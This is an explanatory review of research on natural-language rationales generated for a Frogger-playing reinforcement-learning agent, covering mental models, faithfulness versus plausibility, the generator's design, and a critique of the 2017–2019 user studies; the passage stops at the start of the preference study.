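# How users perceive an agent's generated rationales, and whether detailed ones help them form a stable mental model

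## What are a rationale and a mental model?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why automated systems behave as they do. Some of this work concerns agents, which are programs or robots that choose a series of actions to reach a goal. In one approach, automated rationale generation, a second program produces a rationale for each of the agent's actions, which is a reason in ordinary language, worded as a person might put it. Researchers hope that rationales help users form a mental model of the agent, an internal picture of how it works that they can use to explain and predict what it does.

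The central study on the subject used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a generator that produces two styles of rationale for the same move. For a step to the right, the short-style rationale began "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and gave avoiding them as the reason. The detailed one began "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this leaves "more time to react if a car comes from either side". Both rationales are 22 words long, so this pair differs in scope, with the short style covering cars already beside the frog and the detailed style covering cars that have yet to arrive.

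The short rationales are called focused-view because the generator received only a 7 × 7 window of the board around the frog. For the detailed, complete-view rationales, it used the whole board. Do users see the difference the designers intended, and does the extra detail help them understand the agent? The second question is much harder to answer because the 2019 study recorded what people preferred and why, but did not test what they had understood.

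### The agent and its reasons

*Frogger* is a sequential task because each move changes the situation the frog faces next. Labelling a photograph is different, because the right label depends only on that photograph. A good reason for a move in *Frogger* therefore often has to mention the future, since a step to the right may help the frog only three moves later.

The agent in the 2019 study learned the game by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. Q-learning assigns a score, *Q(s, a)*, to each action *a* in each situation *s*. The score estimates the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and keeps choosing well. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest score.

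*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a literal explanation of such an agent: "the action had the highest Q value given this state". This is true but useless to most players. An explanation that exposes an agent's workings can be much richer. It might display the scores of all the moves, or mark the squares that affected them. But it still describes a computation, and the reader needs some grasp of that computation to use it.

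The 2019 study defines a rationale as a justification of an action "based on how a human would think". A rationale need not reveal how the agent actually decided. The generator learned from people who played *Frogger* and explained their moves aloud, so its output resembles what people say about the game, while the agent chooses its moves using a table of numbers.

People often lack conscious access to the causes of their own behaviour, and when asked for a reason they produce a plausible one on the spot. Listeners accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind, and communication goes well enough. Ehsan and his co-authors proposed that agents could communicate in the same way. They added that non-experts can follow a rationale without training and that rationales can be generated fast enough to keep up with an agent in real time. They acknowledged that the technique gives up an accurate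 view of the decision, and that users who need a deeper explanation may need other tools as well. In 2017 they called the technique "rationalization", but by 2019 they had dropped the word, partly because it suggests making excuses.

The 2017 experiment also provided some evidence for rationales. In it, 53 adults watched three robots behave identically in a redrawn version of *Frogger*. One gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utility values. The robot that gave rationales received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the one that displayed numbers received the most last-place rankings. But bare numbers are a weak comparison, and the experiment did not include a well-designed display of the agent's workings, so the argument for preferring rationales to such a display still relies heavily on the analogy with people.

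That analogy is imperfect because two people have similar minds, while an agent and a person may not. When one person gives another a plausible reason, a reason that would have persuaded the listener has a fair chance of being close to what moved the speaker. But reinforcement learning (the family of methods that includes Q-learning) does not learn to play *Frogger* as people do, as the 2017 paper acknowledges, so there is less reason to expect a human-sounding rationale to match the cause of the agent's action.

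Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss almost exactly this design, a text generator that learns from human explanations, and conclude that its output isn't guaranteed to reflect the system's real reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of convincingness in AI explanations an ethical issue. The stakes are much lower for a frog in a video game, and Ehsan et al. never presented rationales as literal reports, but a user who reads "I moved right to be more centered" may not know that.

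### What users carry in their heads

A mental model does not have to be correct to be useful, but it must let a person predict what the machine will do. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, wrote that people's models of machines are usually inaccurate and incomplete, and that people forget the details when they stop using the machine. He watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit reflected a wrong model of those machines, but it worked on every calculator and saved people from having to remember which ones needed clearing.

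Researchers commonly distinguish functional mental models from structural ones. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes a functional model as knowing how to use a thing without knowing in detail how it works, while a structural model includes how and why it works. For example, a user who knows how to start a *Frogger* agent and when to take over the controls has a functional model. A structural model would include knowing that the agent scores moves by expected reward and receives only the nearby squares. Users who want a rationale to show them how the agent thinks are hoping for a structural model, but a rationale may not give them one because it need not reveal how the agent works.

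Structural knowledge does not always make people better supervisors either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. The experiment varied, among other things, whether a video explained only how to use the assistant or also how it worked. People who saw the fuller video understood the system better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system better led people to trust it too much.

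The two categories don't cover everything people believe about AI, either. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers also work with models built on analogy and models that treat the system as human-like. First-person rationales seem likely to encourage the human-like kind. One participant in the 2017 experiment said of the robot with rationales, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot."

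### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Soundness and completeness come from formal logic. Kulesza and his co-authors applied them to explanations, describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Plausibility and faithfulness come from research on language systems. Stability is a property of the user's mental model, while the other four terms describe explanations.

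| Term | Meaning | *Frogger* example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | How true each part of an explanation is of the system it describes | "I checked the far bank" is unsound if the agent receives only the squares near the frog |
| Completeness | How much of the system an explanation covers | "Right had the highest score" leaves out where the scores came from |
| Plausibility | How reasonable and convincing a rationale seems to a person | "I moved right to avoid the cars" seems reasonable when there are cars on the left |
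| Faithfulness | How far a rationale reflects what actually determined the agent's behaviour | "I moved right to avoid the cars" is faithful if the cars are what made "right" score highest |
| Stability | Whether a user's mental model settles, persists over time and changes only for good reason | A user who concludes that the frog avoids trucks still thinks so next week, and drops the idea only after seeing it hop under one |

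Soundness and faithfulness overlap, but a rationale can be sound without being faithful. Suppose the agent earns a reward for reaching the top of the screen. "I get a reward at the top" is then sound on every move, but it does not explain why the frog went right on a particular move.

The name "complete-view" can also mislead. It means that the generator received the whole board, but its rationales may cover very little of how the agent works. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, expected this generator to draw on information that the game-playing algorithm was not considering. A rationale could therefore become more detailed and convincing by citing things that had no part in the decision.

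The same gap exists for language models. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer or action, and a reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that either can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that produced the output. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers test faithfulness through indirect measures. The results can vary with the task and the model, and there is still no settled way to validate the measures.

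### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have used many methods to find out whether a rationale has improved a user's mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. For this question, the four most important kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are ratings, stated preferences, users' descriptions of the agent, and prediction tests.

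Ratings are the easiest to collect. Participants in the 2019 study marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." These ratings are good evidence of plausibility and of what Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, call satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand. That feeling may be wrong, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Ratings cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

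Some direct evidence also suggests that ratings are a poor guide to understanding. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked students to rate explanations of a text classifier from 1 to 7 and then predict the classifier's behaviour. The change in the percentage of correct predictions between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 ranged from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this range allows for a modest link, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of the prediction test.

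A stated preference adds a direct comparison and, if the researcher asks, a reason. Ehsan and colleagues asked people which style they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake, and why. Most chose the detailed one. Such answers show what people value and what they think would help them, but they are still predictions, in this case about an imaginary robot. According to the study's abstract, participants "preferred detailed rationales to form a stable mental model". This most naturally means that participants wanted a stable mental model, but nobody measured whether they formed one.

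Researchers can measure a mental model more directly by asking users to describe how the system works and checking their descriptions for accuracy. In Kulesza and colleagues' study of a music recommender, 17 people explained why they thought it had chosen each song. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. This method exposes specific mistakes that a ratings scale would miss. For example, every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

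Still, a description includes only what a person manages to put into words. Norman's notation separates the machine, *t*, from the user's mental model of it, *M(t)*, and from the scientist's reconstruction of that model, *C(M(t))*, which may be wrong. Users can understand more than they can explain, and they can also say things they don't understand. The second is a real risk with rationales, because a user can repeat one. A user who says "It likes to stay in the middle" might understand the frog's behavior or might be repeating the last sentence on the screen.

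A prediction test avoids the echo by asking the user what the agent will do in a new or changed situation. The literature calls the underlying property simulatability, and *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) treats users' predictions as one measure of the quality of their mental models. Hase and Bansal describe two versions. In forward simulation, the user predicts the output for a given input, such as the frog's next move on a new *Frogger* board. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees a situation, the agent's response and an explanation, then predicts the response to an altered situation, such as whether the frog would still have gone right without the car on its left. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) apply tests of this kind to language models.

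Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted before they saw any explanations, so that they could credit the explanations only with the improvement. In the forward test, they kept the explained examples separate from the test items. They also balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so that users could not score well just by working out the correct answer themselves. This balance is very important for *Frogger*, because anyone who can play the game can predict a frog that always makes sensible moves, even without a mental model of the agent. A useful test therefore has to include boards where the agent does something odd.

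Even a high prediction score leaves some doubt about what the user has understood. The rationale "It likes to stay in the middle" could help a user predict many moves of an agent that has no such preference, so accurate predictions do not prove that the rationale was faithful. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly, and another in which better diagrams of a system were not associated with better predictions. They recommend using more than one method, and asking people to explain their predictions and state how confident they are in them. Testing whether the mental model lasts also requires bringing the same people back later and asking them to predict again.

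## How were two styles of rationale generated for one agent?

Ehsan and his co-authors treated generating rationales as a translation task. A translation program learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. For *Frogger*, each pair matched a situation in the game and the player's move with what the player said about it. No collection of such pairs existed, so the researchers made two, and only the second included the two styles of rationale.

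### A grammar built from 225 explanations

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues asked 12 people on three continents to play *Frogger* while saying their thoughts aloud. The players uploaded videos of their games to a transcription service and then matched their remarks to their moves. This gave the researchers 225 pairs of an action and a rationale, a small number for training a neural network.

To get more remarks like the players', the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for producing similar sentences. The choice of rule depended on the move and on the frog's coordinates and the board's layout before and after it. The grammar could therefore produce a sentence for every possible move on a board.

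The grammar also made the network's output easier to evaluate. A move has many correct explanations, so a generated sentence can be right without matching the one in the test set. The grammar let the researchers check whether the sentence fitted the right rule, whatever its exact words.

The researchers made three boards, on which cars filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the lower part and logs filled the same share of the upper part. For each rule, they set aside 20% of the examples for testing and copied the rest until they had 1,000. They then blanked out a random 30% of the rows in each copied map to keep the network from memorizing the boards.

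To grade each generated sentence, the researchers compared it with every sentence the grammar could produce, using BLEU, a standard measure of how much two sentences overlap in wording. They counted a success if the closest match came from the same grammar rule as the test example. They discarded any sentence whose best BLEU score was below 0.7. It isn't clear whether discarded sentences counted as errors. If they didn't, the results would look better than they should.

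The network's accuracy was 0.777 on the 25% board, 0.687 on the 50% board and 0.80 on the 75% board. A baseline that always used the most common rule on the board scored 0.168, 0.204 and 0.178, and one that picked sentences at random scored 0.00 on all three.

So the network had learned which kind of remark suits each situation, and it did far better than guessing. But it was learning to reproduce the researchers' own grammar, which would itself have scored 100% on the test, and the test situations came from the same boards as the training examples.

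### Two thousand explanations and no grammar

In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (2018), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues said they replaced a grammar with a larger collection of real explanations because grammars take a lot of work to write. The 2019 study used the same collection.

To collect players' explanations, the researchers built a version of *Frogger* that pauses for 10 seconds after every move. During the pause, the player explains the move aloud and speech-to-text software transcribes the explanation. The player can correct the text immediately and can shorten or extend the pause. In a trial with 14 people, players often repeated a move for the same reason, so the researchers added a button that reuses the last explanation. After the game, players step through a replay of their moves and can correct any explanation.

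Sixty people recruited online gave more than 2,000 explanations in total, in sessions that lasted about 36 minutes on average. The researchers trained the network on this text without cleaning it manually. They relied on the players to correct their own transcripts, and the sample rationales suggest that the players missed some mistakes.

The pause ties each remark to one move. It also means that people explained their moves after making them rather than while choosing them, so they may have made up some of the reasons on the spot. The generator only had to learn what a human reason sounds like, so this matters much less here than in a study of how people play *Frogger*, where it would be a serious flaw.

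### From the board to a sentence

The network has an encoder that processes the game situation and a decoder that produces the sentence. For the input, the researchers turned the board into a string of symbols, one for the contents of each square, and added the frog's position, its most recent action and its remaining lives. According to the 2018 paper, the input is 261 symbols long, with a vocabulary of 491 symbols for the input and 1,104 for the output. A 7 × 7 window has only 49 squares, so 261 presumably refers to the whole board.

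The generator receives the move the agent chose but not the agent's scores for the possible moves, so it has no information about how the agent compared them. It could therefore explain anybody's moves, and for the 2019 user studies, Ehsan and colleagues fed it moves that human players had made with the frog to get the rationales.

The encoder reads the symbols one at a time. After each one, it updates its hidden state, a list of 256 numbers that summarizes the input so far. It does this with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the old summary to keep. The researchers chose GRUs because there was little training data. The 2017 network used a related type of unit, the LSTM, with 300 numbers in its hidden state.

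Accounts of the first network differ slightly. In their 2020 retrospective, Ehsan and Riedl write that both versions used the same network and that the first already had the 7 × 7 window. The 2017 paper gives the input as the layout of the grid and does not mention a window. The original papers are probably more reliable on these details.

The decoder produces the rationale word by word. If *X* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₘ are the words of the sentence, the probability of the whole sentence is

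*p*(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *X*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × … × *p*(*y*ₘ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁, *X*)

Each word therefore depends on the game situation and on the words before it. Training adjusts the network so that the sentences players spoke become more probable. The researchers ran the whole collection through the network 100 times.

In the simplest encoder-decoder networks, the encoder must compress the entire input into one list of numbers before the decoder starts. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) eased this bottleneck with a mechanism called attention. The encoder keeps its hidden state from every position in the input, and the decoder can draw on different positions for different output words.

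The *Frogger* generators use a version of attention from Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. Call the decoder's state at word *t* *d*ₜ, and the encoder's state at input position *i* *e*ᵢ. The weight on position *i* is

*a*ₜ(*i*) = exp(score(*d*ₜ, *e*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(score(*d*ₜ, *e*ⱼ))

and the decoder receives the weighted average

*c*ₜ = Σᵢ *a*ₜ(*i*) *e*ᵢ

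The score measures how relevant a position is to the next word. In the simplest of the three versions that Luong and colleagues tried, it is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. If there were only three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first would contribute most to the average. The decoder combines this average with its own state to choose the next word, then calculates new weights for the word after that.

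In *Frogger*, the network might put most of its weight on a nearby truck just before it produces the word "truck". These weights show only which parts of the input affected the generator's choice of words, so they aren't evidence that the truck made the agent move.

### A window or the whole board

Both styles came from the same collection of explanations. The researchers changed the network's input and expected the style to change as a result. They neither asked players to speak in two styles nor sorted the explanations by length.

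Suppose a player says she moved left because a log on the far side of the river was drifting away. A network that receives the whole board can learn to connect that remark with the distant log. If the log is outside the network's window, the input doesn't show when such a remark makes sense, so the network will do better by learning remarks it can predict from nearby squares.

The focused-view generator's window reaches three squares in each direction from the frog. The researchers had found that the Q-learning agent played well with a limited window, so they gave the generator the same one. They thought a good explanation of a single move usually needs no more context. They expected short rationales about the frog's immediate surroundings and its next step.

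The researchers expected the complete-view generator to produce longer rationales that covered the wider situation and longer-term plans. During training, they also added noise by giving each square a 20% chance of having its contents replaced with a dummy value, so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one square. They hoped this would stop it from learning accidental patterns and give every part of the board an equal chance to influence the rationale.

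They saw a trade-off between giving the generator only the information the agent needs and giving it more, which would make the learning problem harder. Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering". That is true of the squares the agent receives, but a generator without access to the agent's scores cannot identify which of those squares mattered.

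The two generators also differ both in how much of the board they receive and in whether they trained with noise, so nobody can tell which of the two produced a given difference in their rationales. The wider view is the obvious explanation, but noise could matter too. If any car can be missing from its input, a network might learn to produce phrases that suit many boards, such as having "more time to react". Separating the two causes would take two more generators, one with a noisy window and one with a clean view of the whole board, and the 2019 study included neither.

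This does not affect the study's findings about what users noticed and preferred, since users did read two different sets of rationales. It does mean that a designer who wants detailed rationales cannot assume that showing a generator more of the board will be enough, though they can copy the whole complete-view setup.

### The four published pairs

Ehsan and colleagues published one pair of rationales for each direction the frog can move. The complete-view rationale for moving right is the more forward-looking of its pair, since it mentions being "more centered". But the frog's position is part of the basic input, separate from the picture of the board, so a generator with only the small window should also be able to determine whether the frog is near the middle.

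The pair for moving up shows much less of the intended contrast. The focused-view rationale is that "The path in front of me was clear", so it was safe to go forward. The complete-view rationale has "making sure that the truck won't hit me" and then "so I can move forward one spot", which only restates the move. It is only one word longer, and although it names a particular danger, it includes no more planning ahead.

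The difference is much clearer on the river. For a move to the left, the focused-view rationale is "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete-view rationale is that "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time", followed by a plan to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". The player whose speech this came from probably said that the logs on top are not going to arrive, and "law" is almost certainly "log".

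For moving down, the focused-view rationale is "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete-view rationale explains that "the middle log was not going to come in time" and that the frog must make sure "the laws are aligned when I jump all three of them". It gives a plan covering several jumps, as the designers wanted, but it has the same mistake, so a reader has to work out what "the laws" means.

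"Law" sounds like "log" and "or" sounds like "are", so these look like speech-to-text errors that players failed to correct. The network could not detect the errors, so it learned "law" as another word people use when talking about the river. Both rationales with this mistake are complete-view ones, so users who compared the styles were also comparing cleaner text with messier text.

The labels "short" and "detailed" obscure how much the difference in length varies. On the road, the paired rationales are almost equally long. On the river, the complete-view rationales have 37 and 34 words, against 13 and 12 for the focused-view ones. This may be a coincidence, since there are only four pairs, chosen as illustrations. But players may also have had more to say about the river, where crossing means timing several moving logs.

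The paired rationales also give different reasons for the same move. The frog steps back to avoid falling off in one rationale, and because the middle log will be late in the other. Both reasons could be true, and a person might well have had both in mind.

Generators no longer need a purpose-built collection of explanations like the one from the *Frogger* players. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give an existing language model a few examples and a set of rules that approximates the agent's behaviour. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use several language models to answer people's questions about an agent's actions.

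## How did people judge the generated rationales?

In the 2017 experiment with three robots, Ehsan and colleagues asked people to imagine living in a protective dome and depending on the robots to fetch the food they needed to survive. The researchers named the robots by letter to avoid influencing anyone. Robot A gave rationales, Robot B announced its moves, and Robot C displayed numbers. Each participant watched three videos in which the robots succeeded and three in which they failed, then ranked the robots by how satisfying they found what each one expressed and explained their ranking.

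The robots' rankings differed by more than chance would explain (Friedman test, χ² = 45.481, p < 0.001). If people had ranked at random, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. When the robots were compared two at a time, people ranked rationales above announcements (p = 0.0059) and both above numbers (p < 0.001 each). Rankings record only order, so these tests don't measure how much more satisfying the rationales were.

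The researchers found four themes in the participants' reasons. The most common was explanatory power, and one person described being able to "get into" the rationale robot's mind. Others found this robot relatable, or enjoyed its playfulness, which the researchers call its ludic quality. One participant wrote, "I couldn't wait to see what he would say next!" Participants disagreed about the fourth theme, adequate detail. One complained that the rationale robot "talks too much", another liked the announcing robot for being "nice and simple", and a third wanted a combination of both.

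Relatability and playfulness can make a robot satisfying without helping anyone understand it. Besides giving reasons, the rationale robot had more personality and talked more than the announcing robot, so it is hard to know how much of its lead came from the reasons.

Ehsan and his co-authors wanted to find out next how inaccurate a rationale could be before people lost confidence in the agent. Their 2019 perception study included remarks about the wrong situation, but it did not add errors step by step.

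### Sixty ratings per person

For the perception study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 128 people online and split them into two groups of 64. Everyone watched five videos, each showing one move by the frog and three rationales for it, labelled only with letters.

The generator produced one of the three rationales, which was focused-view for the first group and complete-view for the second. Another was the best human rationale for the move. Three researchers chose it from the players' explanations, first separately and then by discussion until they all agreed. The last was chosen at random from the same explanations, so it was also human speech, but usually about a different moment in the game.

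Participants rated each rationale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on four statements, which gave 12 ratings per video and 60 in all:

- **Confidence:** the rationale makes me confident in the character's ability to do its task.
- **Human-likeness:** it looks as though a human made it.
- **Adequate justification:** it adequately justifies the action.
- **Understandability:** it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

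The researchers developed these statements from trial runs, informal interviews and existing models of why people accept new technology. They linked understandability to "perceived ease of use" in one of those models, so the understandability rating measures how easily people could follow the rationale.

There was no way to check the understandability ratings. Human players made the moves in the videos, so the true reason for each of the agent's moves was whatever the player had been thinking at the time.

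### Better than random, worse than the best human

The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four statements, by an estimated 1.90 points on the five-point scale (p < 0.001). The best human rationales scored significantly higher still. In a news item about the study, Georgia Tech called the generated rationales "a close second" and reported that people had ranked the three kinds, although they had rated each one separately.

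Random rationales scored lower than generated ones even on human-likeness, although people had spoken all the random ones and a network had produced the generated ones. Participants can't have been judging the wording alone. A remark about a truck that isn't there may sound like a machine's mistake even when a person said it.

Participants were more or less confident in the frog's ability depending on which rationale they had just read. All three rationales in a video accompanied the same move by the same frog, so any difference in confidence had to come from the text.

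### Why the best human rationales lost points

Both groups judged the same human rationales, but the group that saw them beside complete-view rationales gave them lower scores. Ehsan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that people rated the three rationales relative to one another because all three were on the screen together. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which a good answer seems less good beside another strong one. The other results fit this explanation. Complete-view rationales scored higher than focused-view ones, but the two groups' overall ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.79), as expected if people gave a similar total number of points and divided them differently.

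Contrast effects are not always large. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored between one and four translations at a time on a scale of 0 to 100. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about 0.5 points on average. Translators also agreed more closely when they saw three translations at once, with two translators' scores for the same translation differing by 17.0 points on average, compared with 20.0 when each translation appeared alone. But the translators had a written description of what each range of scores meant, and they marked the errors before giving a score. The *Frogger* participants had only degrees of agreement to go by, so they may have relied more on comparison.

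The contrast effect makes it difficult to compare the two generated styles, because no participant rated both. Ratings from separate groups can mislead even when everyone uses the same scale. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the size of a single number on a 10-point slider. Those who saw −2 rated it 2.37 on average, and those who saw 2 rated it 1.58, though presumably nobody believes that −2 is larger. Seeing −2 probably made people think of other negative numbers, and it looks fairly large beside them.

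In every video, two of the three rationales were the same for both *Frogger* groups, which should have helped keep their use of the scale similar. But the two groups still scored the human rationales differently, so the shared rationales were not a fixed reference point for comparing the groups.

The researchers also seem to have treated every score as independent in the test that favoured complete-view rationales (p < 0.001), although a person who rates one rationale generously will tend to rate the others generously too. If they did, the result is less certain than its p-value implies. The test has 1,530 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. If the researchers averaged each person's ratings over the five videos, 128 people with 12 scores each would give 1,536 scores, and subtracting six for the averages of three kinds of rationale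 in two groups leaves exactly 1,530.

When Ehsan and colleagues first published this comparison, in their 2018 workshop paper, they called the design "suggestive" and wrote that it could not prove any claim about the difference between the two groups. That caution seems right. The complete-view rationales probably did make a better impression, but these ratings are a poor measure of how much better. Settling the question required the same people to read both styles, which the researchers arranged in a second study with new participants.

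### What participants said they were looking for

After each video, participants had to explain their ratings in their own words. The researchers labelled the reasons, grouped the labels into themes and discussed the themes until they agreed on five, which they call components.

| Component | What a rationale with it does | Ratings it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Correctly describes the events that matter on the board | Confidence, adequate justification, understandability |
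| Intelligibility | Reads coherently, with few errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | Shows a grasp of the rules of the environment | Confidence, adequate justification |
| Relatability | Gives its reason in a way people can identify with | Human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | Shows planning and foresight | Confidence, human-likeness |

The designers hoped the complete-view generator would produce strategic detail, but participants did not mention it when explaining their last two ratings. They did say that planning ahead made the frog seem more capable, and it also affected how human the rationale seemed. When they explained why a rationale had helped them understand the frog, they talked about accuracy and relatability. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not vary the components one at a time, and people's accounts of their own ratings may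 be wrong. Still, it is an early reason to doubt that more detailed rationales help people understand an agent better.

Participants had less confidence in rationales that were hard to follow, but clear language was not enough if the rationale showed no awareness or planning. Redundant information also lowered their confidence, and one person objected to a rationale for "just stating the obvious". Another had "very low confidence" after reading two rationales, one random and one focused-view, that mentioned an object that wasn't there or put events in the wrong order. The generator could evidently make the same kind of mistake as a random choice, though it must have done so less often.

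People disagreed about how human-like the rationales were because they had different ideas of what humans are like. Some took typos and spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer. Others thought only a person could have produced text without errors, because a computer "does not have the knowledge to understand what is going on". Some also considered it human to predict what will happen next, while others associated logical planning with the rigid thinking of a computer. An average rating does not show this disagreement, since correcting the generator's spelling could make a rationale seem more human to one reader and less human to another without changing the average.

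Many participants said that how understandable a rationale was depended on whether it fitted the situation, not on its length. One participant found a focused-view rationale more helpful than a human one, though focused-view rationales were typically shorter. According to the 2018 workshop paper, this participant's reason was that the frog did not have to move just because there was a car in front of it.

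The length of a rationale may affect how people judge it. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people tended to give higher ratings to explanations with more words. The correlation was 0.458, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Longer explanations may simply contain more useful information, so this does not prove that people prefer length for its own sake. But the raters also favoured a set of explanations that could not have been factually correct about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked. They had no easy way of knowing this, whereas the *Frogger* participants could at least check a rationale against the board.

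Participants could not check a rationale against the frog's actual reasons, however, so contextual accuracy does not guarantee faithfulness. Relatability is even weaker evidence of it. Some participants judged how well a rationale helped them understand by asking, in one person's words, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Someone who uses that test will rate an agent highly if it appears to think as they do, whether or not it does.

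The researchers replaced the letters that participants had used with the names of the styles to make the published quotations easier to read, but this seems to have introduced errors. In the 2019 paper, participant 11 praises both a complete-view and a focused-view rationale for the same move, although each person saw only one of the two styles. In the 2018 version, the same participant dismisses both the random and the best human rationale as irrelevant, while in the 2019 version they dismiss only the random one. The five components are probably still reliable because they draw on many more answers, but a single quotation is weak evidence for any claim about one style.

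### A low baseline

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random rationales were easy to beat, and conclude only that the generated rationales are not nonsense. The result is still informative. The random rationales were fluent human remarks about *Frogger*, so to beat them the generator must have learned to match its rationales to the situation. But this does not show that the reasons it gives are good, because a generated rationale can beat a random one simply by not mentioning a truck that isn't there.

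A harder test would compare rationales with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that these make a better baseline than no explanation, because almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, whatever its quality. In their chess tutor, a placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous," which users already knew because the tutor always recommended the best move. An informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." According to Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, this line of research shows that users find placebic and informative explanations equally satisfying.

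An empty reason in *Frogger* might be "I moved right because it was the best move." It fits any step to the right and can't misdescribe the board, so the generated rationales would probably outscore it by less than 1.90 points, if at all. The 2017 experiment didn't test an empty reason either. Its announcing robot gave no reasons, so we don't know whether an empty reason would have satisfied people as well as a real one.

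When Ehsan and his co-authors ran their studies, they had little precedent for comparing rationales with placebic, or empty, explanations. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), published the same year as the perception study, describes itself as the first user study of whether empty explanations win as much trust as real ones. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, they roughly did for a prototype nutrition app, though the study was small. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that placebic comparisons were still rare six years later. It also describes an experiment in which empty explanations increased trust only when people believed that a human had written them. If that result holds more widely, it is especially important to compare rationales that sound human with placebic ones.

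*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) still uses ratings of this kind. Explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. Without a comparison to placebic explanations, it is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from an explanation's content and how much from simply being given one.

### Five moves in one session

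The perception study covered only five moves: two up and one in each other direction, spread across the road, the river and the boundary between them. The researchers had tried the task on 12 people and found that more than five moves tired them out. As a result, participants judged each style by five rationales, so one unrepresentative rationale made up a fifth of the evidence. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this, but the researchers could have shown each participant a different five moves from a larger set.

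They also gave every move equal weight. They point out that a mistake at a critical moment may damage confidence more than the same mistake at a harmless one, and that an average can't show this.

Everyone in the perception study saw the rationales for the first time, in a session of about 49 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that novelty may have affected the ratings. In the 2017 comments, one participant couldn't wait to hear the robot's next remark after watching only six videos. After a few hundred moves, that participant might feel differently, and more people might agree that the robot talks too much.

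## Did users perceive the differences the designers intended?

In their second experiment, the preference study, Ehsan and colleagues showed 65 new participants the focused-view and complete-view rationales side by side. They reused the moves and generated rationales from the perception study but left out the human rationales. Participants knew the styles only as System A and System B and were not told how either worked.

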